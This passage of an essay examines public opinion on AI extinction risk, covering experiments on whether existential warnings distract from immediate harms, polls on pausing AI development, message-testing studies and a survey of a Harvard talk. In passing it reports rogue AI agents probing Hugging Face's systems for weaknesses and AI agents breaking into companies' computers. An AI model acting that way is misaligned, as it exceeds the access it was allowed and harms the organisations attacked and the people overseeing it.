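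They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that concern about one danger can draw attention to other dangers. They allow for some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might reduce discrimination without making a future superintelligence any safer. Overall, they judge the Distraction Argument largely unsupported.

Their examples show that present harms still get attention, but not that they get as much as they would if nobody worried about extinction. Interest in nearly everything about AI grew after ChatGPT, so attention to bias could have risen each year and still have been lower than it would otherwise have been. California's legislature also spent time debating and passing the vetoed bill, and nobody knows how it would have used that time instead. The critics had no measurements either. Finding out whether warnings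 about extinction distract people required showing people the warnings and checking whether they became less concerned about other harms.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

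Each experiment divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

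Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The researchers asked the capability question in February. They later realised that it might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and used all three measures in June.

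People in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. This was true regardless of which headlines they had read.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. If these headlines distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and values below .05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

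| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
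| Immediate risks: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

Three of the ten changes are significant after adjustment, and all three are increases. In February, reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the Distraction Argument predicts.

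The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People who had read about the end of humanity seemed to find discrimination or misinformation a little less important by comparison. The larger experiment in June did not replicate this result. Its unadjusted p-value of .45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Even a fall of 0.2 would be small on a ten-point scale. However, the June experiment had no British participants, so we can't tell from it whether British participants accounted for most of the drop in May.

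#### What five headlines can show

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the Distraction Argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the most frightening story. If that were so, the rise of about a quarter of a point in worry about existential risks should have come with a fall in worry about immediate ones. Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the reply to the CAIS statement, responded to the results by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

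But the headlines had only a small effect. A rise of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale, and the researchers measured it straight after people had read the headlines. Years of frightening coverage might have a different effect. The warnings of September 2026 provide a rough check. Quinnipiac's polls found that Americans' views of AI's effect on daily life had hardly changed since March. It doesn't look as if those warnings distracted people from other harms either, although much else happened in those six months.

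The three measures also record people's beliefs rather than their attention. Someone who reads about extinction every morning could still believe that biased hiring software is common and harmful, but never again think about that software long enough to write to a politician. These ratings would not show that person as distracted, though this is the kind of distraction the critics mean.

The experiments compared people who read about existential threats with a control group that read no headlines. That comparison also can't measure what readers miss when stories about extinction replace stories about other harms. For example, a newspaper may drop a story about faulty facial recognition to make room for one about extinction, and its readers then don't learn about the facial recognition problem.

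Hoes and Gilardi use "existential" and "catastrophic" almost interchangeably, so their results don't separate fear of extinction from fear of a disaster that some people would survive.

### Money, laws and agendas

The critics were often talking about institutions, which the experiments didn't test. Hoes worded the result carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones.

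A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about other harms, but an institution has to divide limited time and money between them. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on superintelligence, it has six left for everything else, including present harms such as deepfakes. But if it would have held only five days of hearings without the fear of superintelligence, present harms have gained a day. Whether concern about extinction takes resources from other harms therefore depends on what the institution would otherwise have done, which is hard to observe.

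Existential risk has attracted money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, an international summit that the British prime minister convened in 2023, and a California bill that the governor vetoed. The paper questions whether the arguments for existential risk are good enough to justify so much interest. That is a reasonable challenge to whether the money is well spent, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to people working on bias or privacy. A donor who fears extinction might instead have given it to pandemic prevention or kept it.

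Some evidence suggests that work on present harms hasn't lost funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive grants after extinction became a popular topic. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million that August, more than its three earlier grants to the group combined. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown. Copyright may have been an exception, since searches for it seemed lower than expected when interest in existential risk was high. The analysis covered only the first months after the CAIS statement, and foundations often decide on grants long before they announce them.

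Swoboda and colleagues also note that an international summit is a natural place to discuss extinction, just as a climate summit focuses more on global warming than on local air pollution. The topic of such a summit is weak evidence of a government's priorities at home.

Narayanan now doubts the political version of the argument too. He thinks that in many cases since Biden's executive order, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but he is well informed and used to support the argument.

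Others still hold that worry about extinction crowds out worry about other harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that policy attention and funding go towards rules for superintelligence, even though nobody can design those rules until a superintelligence exists. It also suggests that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of avoiding an apocalypse. The impact ratings in the Zurich experiments come close to testing this second claim, because people who accept a harm in this way would probably rate it as less significant. Participants gave lower ratings in May but not in June.

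Testing the claim about institutions would require different evidence, such as records of how legislatures and foundations divided their time and money before and after they took up extinction, compared with similar bodies that never did. Without that evidence, the critics could still be right about governments, even though they seem to be wrong about newspaper readers.

### Do worries about AI rise and fall together?

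A study by Clearer Thinking found that people who were very worried about a future superintelligence tended to worry more about scams or unemployment, not less as crowding out might suggest. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how the organisation asked 403 people in the United States in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

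People who were more concerned about any one of the 16 problems tended to be more concerned about each of the others. The average correlation across the 120 pairs of problems was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means that concern about one problem doesn't help predict concern about the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly.

Clearer Thinking also ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why many answers move together. For instance, pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in physics and history, and one score for each pupil's general ability can sum up much of this pattern. In this study, the equivalent score is how worried a person is about AI in general. This factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. The rest came from opinions about particular problems and from the carelessness and guesswork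 found in any survey.

Travis M. presents the correlations and the factor as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern, but they are nearly the same piece. When 16 answers have an average correlation of 0.48, the main factor will account for about half of the variation as a matter of arithmetic:

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 0.51

A separate American survey provides better support. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined eight questions about AI concerns into one scale with an alpha of .87, where alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. For eight questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between them, almost the same as Clearer Thinking's.

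The pattern may extend beyond AI. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults to sort people into four groups by their views of AI's risks. The groups that were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as bigger problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues explain this with a theory that people judge all kinds of hazards according to a general worldview. Another possible explanation is that some people pick the high end of every scale, which would produce the same correlations and make worries look more closely connected than they are.

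#### Superintelligence came thirteenth

Clearer Thinking's list had an item on superintelligence but none on extinction. The short definition of superintelligence described an AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". About half of the participants also read a longer description, which ended with a warning that an out-of-control superintelligence could wipe out every living thing on the planet. Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

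Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 items, above only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Many of the middle items were too close together to rank reliably, so superintelligence's exact position means little, but it was clearly below the top three. Its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). As in Zurich, people worried about the speculative danger, but less than about familiar ones.

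The study can't show whether fear of extinction belongs with the other worries. The superintelligence item was only one of 16, and a factor analysis can't find a separate group of worries about humanity's survival if the list includes hardly any. Hoes and Gilardi did find that existential and immediate risks fell under different factors. The two results are compatible because factors can be distinct and still correlated, as mathematical and verbal ability are.

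The correlations don't refute the Distraction Argument either. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and holidays, yet any household that spends an extra £100 on food has £100 less for its holiday. Similarly, anxious people may worry more about everything, but each of them still has limited time to act on those worries. The Zurich experiments are better evidence because they changed what people read and then measured the effect.

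#### How unusual is the "not extinction" combination?

Someone who dismisses extinction but fears other harms from AI seems to go against the general tendency, but may not be very unusual, because the worries are only loosely linked. With a correlation of 0.48, one worry accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in another (0.48 squared).

Suppose worry about extinction has the same correlation, 0.48, with worry about surveillance, and that both follow a bell curve. Of the half of the population that worries less about extinction, about 34 percent (roughly one-sixth of the whole population) would be in the more worried half on surveillance, compared with 50 percent if the two worries were unrelated and none if they were perfectly correlated. With 15 harms instead of one, many more people in that half would be unusually worried about at least one.

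People who worry more than average about extinction also tend to worry more than average about other AI harms. Most people who worry about other harms but not extinction need not be exceptions to this. Far more Americans are concerned about deepfakes than about AI ending the human race, so a person can be less worried than average about both and still be concerned about deepfakes but not extinction. The exceptions are people like Schneier, who rejected the extinction claim but worries more than most about nearly everything else AI might do.

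## What do people who reject extinction want done, and what changes their minds?

People can want action on AI without believing that it could cause extinction. Schneier rejected the extinction claim but wanted as much effort put into AI as into future pandemics, and polls from 2026 suggest that many Americans want action without thinking extinction likely. Much less is known about how to change the minds of people who reject the extinction claim, because nobody appears to have run an experiment on them.

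### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Several polls in September 2026 asked Americans how fast AI should develop. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered four options, 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said companies should slow down.

Public First gave people a starker choice in its poll for Politico. According to The Express Tribune, 48 percent said AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. CBS News concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

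The CBS result helps explain why 48 percent chose a pause in one poll and only 30 percent chose to stop in another. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown, and nearly half did. Without that option, many of them would presumably have chosen a pause. The phrase "good enough" may also have led some people to choose a pause because they were satisfied with today's chatbots, rather than out of fear.

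None of these pollsters appears to have published answers broken down by belief about extinction, but the totals give some lower bounds. In Public First's poll, 37 percent of adults called the risk of AI destroying humanity significant or almost certain. Since 48 percent wanted a pause, at least 11 percent wanted one without rating the risk that highly. And since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15 percent saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

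Quinnipiac's totals are less informative. A quarter of its sample was unconcerned about human survival, and 77 percent wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, so anywhere from 2 to 25 percent of adults could hold both views.

Party differences also suggest that support for a pause depends on more than belief in the risk. Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain". Yet 58 percent of Harris voters wanted a pause and 28 percent wanted development to continue, compared with 44 and 40 percent of Trump voters. The gap may partly reflect that Harris voters were more likely to see at least a moderate risk. Trump's own opposition to a slowdown, which he fears would give China an advantage, may also contribute.

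That explanation of Trump's position comes from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports another national poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. The September warnings can't have created this opinion, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63 percent, for February.

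A poll taken between those two found that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Together, the polls imply that at least a third of Americans think AI is moving too fast but don't think it is likely to kill everyone. The estimate is rough because it combines different samples, and some people in that third may still see a serious chance of extinction.

Many people want more AI regulation even though they don't expect AI to harm the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. Sixty-eight percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39 percent expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. So at least 29 percent wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect,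 let alone a fatal one.

### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

The 27 percent figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, discussed the results under the headline that 25 percent of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

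Those three numbers are enough to fill in a whole table:

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About two thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue did not say that extinction was likely (first column). That is as informative as the surprising result in the top row, which made the headline.

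Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction seems to make little difference to whether a voter names AI as a top issue. About 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely did so (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of the rest (4 out of 73). Rounding in the published figures could widen this gap or reverse it. Even if the gap is as wide as rounding allows, roughly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely put two other issues ahead of AI.

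Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. As evidence, they point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters care more.

This is plausible, but "don't care" is too strong. A voter who ranks AI third counts as not caring, and so does someone who expects extinction in 300 years and is worried about this year's rent. Others may believe that nothing they do will make a difference, and they have some reason to. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans see either major party as better at handling AI, so even voters who think the issue is important can't easily use it to choose between the parties.

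The belief may also be shallow. Someone who has never thought about whether AI could cause human extinction can tell a pollster that it's likely and soon forget the question. That would fit Rethink Priorities' 2023 finding that most people hardly worried about AI from day to day.

People who don't expect extinction have other reasons to want action. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In that poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Distrust of the leaders of AI companies is another reason. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in them, and people can want independent checks on leaders they distrust without having a theory of what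 would go wrong.

People who agree on a slowdown may disagree about when it should end. A slowdown that lasts "until their safety can be evaluated" suits a person who fears that AI will escape human control. It wouldn't help Theusch, because a truck that passes every safety test threatens his job more than one that fails. Belief in extinction probably also matters more when people are asked to give up more. Many would accept somewhat slower progress to prevent deepfakes, but giving up the technology for decades is easier to justify if the alternative might be everyone's death.

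### Seismic's eighteen messages

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk to the public about other harms, even if extinction worries them most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. All four work in advocacy, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which ran the research. They say warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they have no motive to belittle the extinction claim, but they do have an interest in showing that their own strategy works.

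They propose three psychological barriers to warnings about extinction:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world and dismissing the message.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People who can't picture how fast something grows when it keeps doubling will find a scenario of rapid AI progress unrealistic.
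- **Lack of personal connection.** People engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers apply to AI. Some of their own examples also weaken their case. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern, although it confronted viewers with mass death. They answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and knew about Hiroshima. That could explain why nuclear war felt more personal than AI does, but not why the reminder of death didn't put people off.

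They also identify a group they call World Guardians, who are unusually worried about AI's effect on future generations but feel their own jobs are fairly safe. Sixty percent of this group think AI has too little regulation, a higher share than in any other group. Evidently some people will support action on a risk that doesn't affect them personally.

The message test is more useful than the theory. On 20 and 21 October 2025, an online survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to.

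Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

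This kind of test makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every message convincing, but it shows only how the messages compare. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last if the five other themes persuaded more. Everyone in the test saw messages, so there was no control group, and the test didn't measure what people believed about extinction or whether they later signed anything.

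Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could also lower a theme's average considerably. Mental health did poorly mostly because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though probably not high enough to overtake jobs.

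The result for weapons suggests that deadliness alone doesn't put people off. Such weapons are among the likelier ways for AI to help kill a very large number of people, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. People know what weapons do. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, so a campaign about weapons would reach a different audience from one about inequality, which did best among people aged 25 to 34.

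The strategy could let people who think extinction is impossible help prevent it without changing their minds, but only if anger about everyday harms leads to rules that also apply to extreme ones. Trippenbach and colleagues use the example of teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Public pressure over such deaths could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also be useful against more powerful systems. But they concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

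### Making the danger feel real

The political message testers at Engagious reached a partly similar conclusion in August 2026, but they kept catastrophe in the message. They had planned to start with people's present worries about AI, use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then argue for regulation. In their focus groups, they found this wasn't enough, because people needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible.

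In a second round, Engagious told participants about an incident at Hugging Face, the AI company whose systems OpenAI's rogue agents had probed for weaknesses. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Some of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 had mentioned films to dismiss the risk, but the comparison didn't stop these participants from taking it seriously. Engagious suspects that its script encouraged the references by admitting AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Focus groups are small and their members influence one another, so this is more a promising idea for an experiment than a finding.

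Two experiments on other subjects show that making a danger feel closer doesn't reliably change what people want done. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write short stories about their own lives after something had gone wrong, with an AI suggesting how to continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the writers imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 participants, they imagined a day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. Both experiments compared the writers with people who read a ready-made story on the same subject and people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

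Writing a personal story made both dangers feel closer than the ready-made story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But support for science funding rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, while support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54. The first increase would move an average person ahead of about 56 percent of the comparison group, and the second ahead of about 70 percent. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

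Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites because people's views on them are less polarised. If that explanation is right, a similar exercise about AI extinction might have worked better in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, than it would now.

Telling people that the threat is closer may not change their minds either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang randomly divided Americans into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth received no date. People told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates.

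This result is discouraging for anyone trying to persuade people who say "not yet", because an earlier date should worry them more if timing were their real objection. But participants may not have believed the dates, and people may respond differently to the prospect of losing a job than to the prospect of everyone dying. The experiment also took place two years before AI agents began breaking into companies' computers.

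### An evening at Harvard

The clearest record of people becoming more worried about existential risk comes from a talk that Nate Soares of MIRI gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people, about half of those present.

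Participants chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer was 40 to 60 percent, ten times the median of the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The participants had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, so they were not a typical audience.

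Afterwards the median was one range higher, at 60 to 80 percent. Each range is 20 points wide, and a few people crossing a boundary can move the median from one to the next. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer than before, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs.

How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

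| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. This pattern fits the idea that arguments have most of their effect the first time people hear them. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly found larger effects among people who knew less about science funding or satellites. Earlier exposure to the arguments may also help explain why Field's short readings hardly changed AI experts' views. The drop among the Harvard experts came from two people and may mean nothing.

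Random changes of mind would have gone up and down about equally often, so something about the evening probably caused the rise. It need not have been the arguments, since people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. They also did not report a later follow-up, so the effect could have faded within a week. Soares was measuring the success of his own talk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

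Almost everyone already agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk, so the share who agreed rose only from 93 to 96 percent, a net gain of two people. The talk mostly strengthened the views of existing supporters, as the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

### People who start out rejecting extinction

No published study through 2026 appears to have measured whether people who initially rejected the extinction claim changed their minds. The Harvard survey came closest, because it recorded everyone's estimate beforehand and labelled its lowest range, under 5 percent, "very unlikely or impossible". Kestin and Soares don't report how the estimates of people in that range changed, but they do report that a person's starting estimate did not significantly predict whether it would change. This hints that sceptics in the audience were about as open to persuasion as everyone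 else, though sceptics who chose to attend may differ from those who didn't.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments still appear to be the best randomised comparison of messages about extinction with messages about other harms. But they report only averages, so they don't show whether people who reject extinction changed their minds. Belief in existential threats rose by about a quarter of a point, which could mean that one person in four moved up by a point, that all of those people were already half convinced, and that firm sceptics didn't move at all.

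Researchers could test this directly by asking people whether AI could cause extinction and why, then selecting those who say no. They would randomly give each person a reply to their own reason, a reply to a reason they hadn't mentioned, or no reply, and ask everyone the same questions again a few weeks later. If replies to people's own reasons changed no more minds than the other replies did, that would suggest that people's opinions don't depend on the reasons they give.

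Such replies would need careful wording. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that comparing AI with nuclear war or climate change might provoke a backlash, because people care a great deal about those problems or find the comparison implausible. Its data couldn't show whether this was happening. Dropping the comparison would have a drawback too, since the comparison makes clear that the warning is about something much bigger than unemployment.

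Researchers would also have to ask what people want done, both before and after they see a persuasive message. In The Argument's poll, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to make AI a top issue, so persuading a sceptic that AI could kill everyone might not change their vote.
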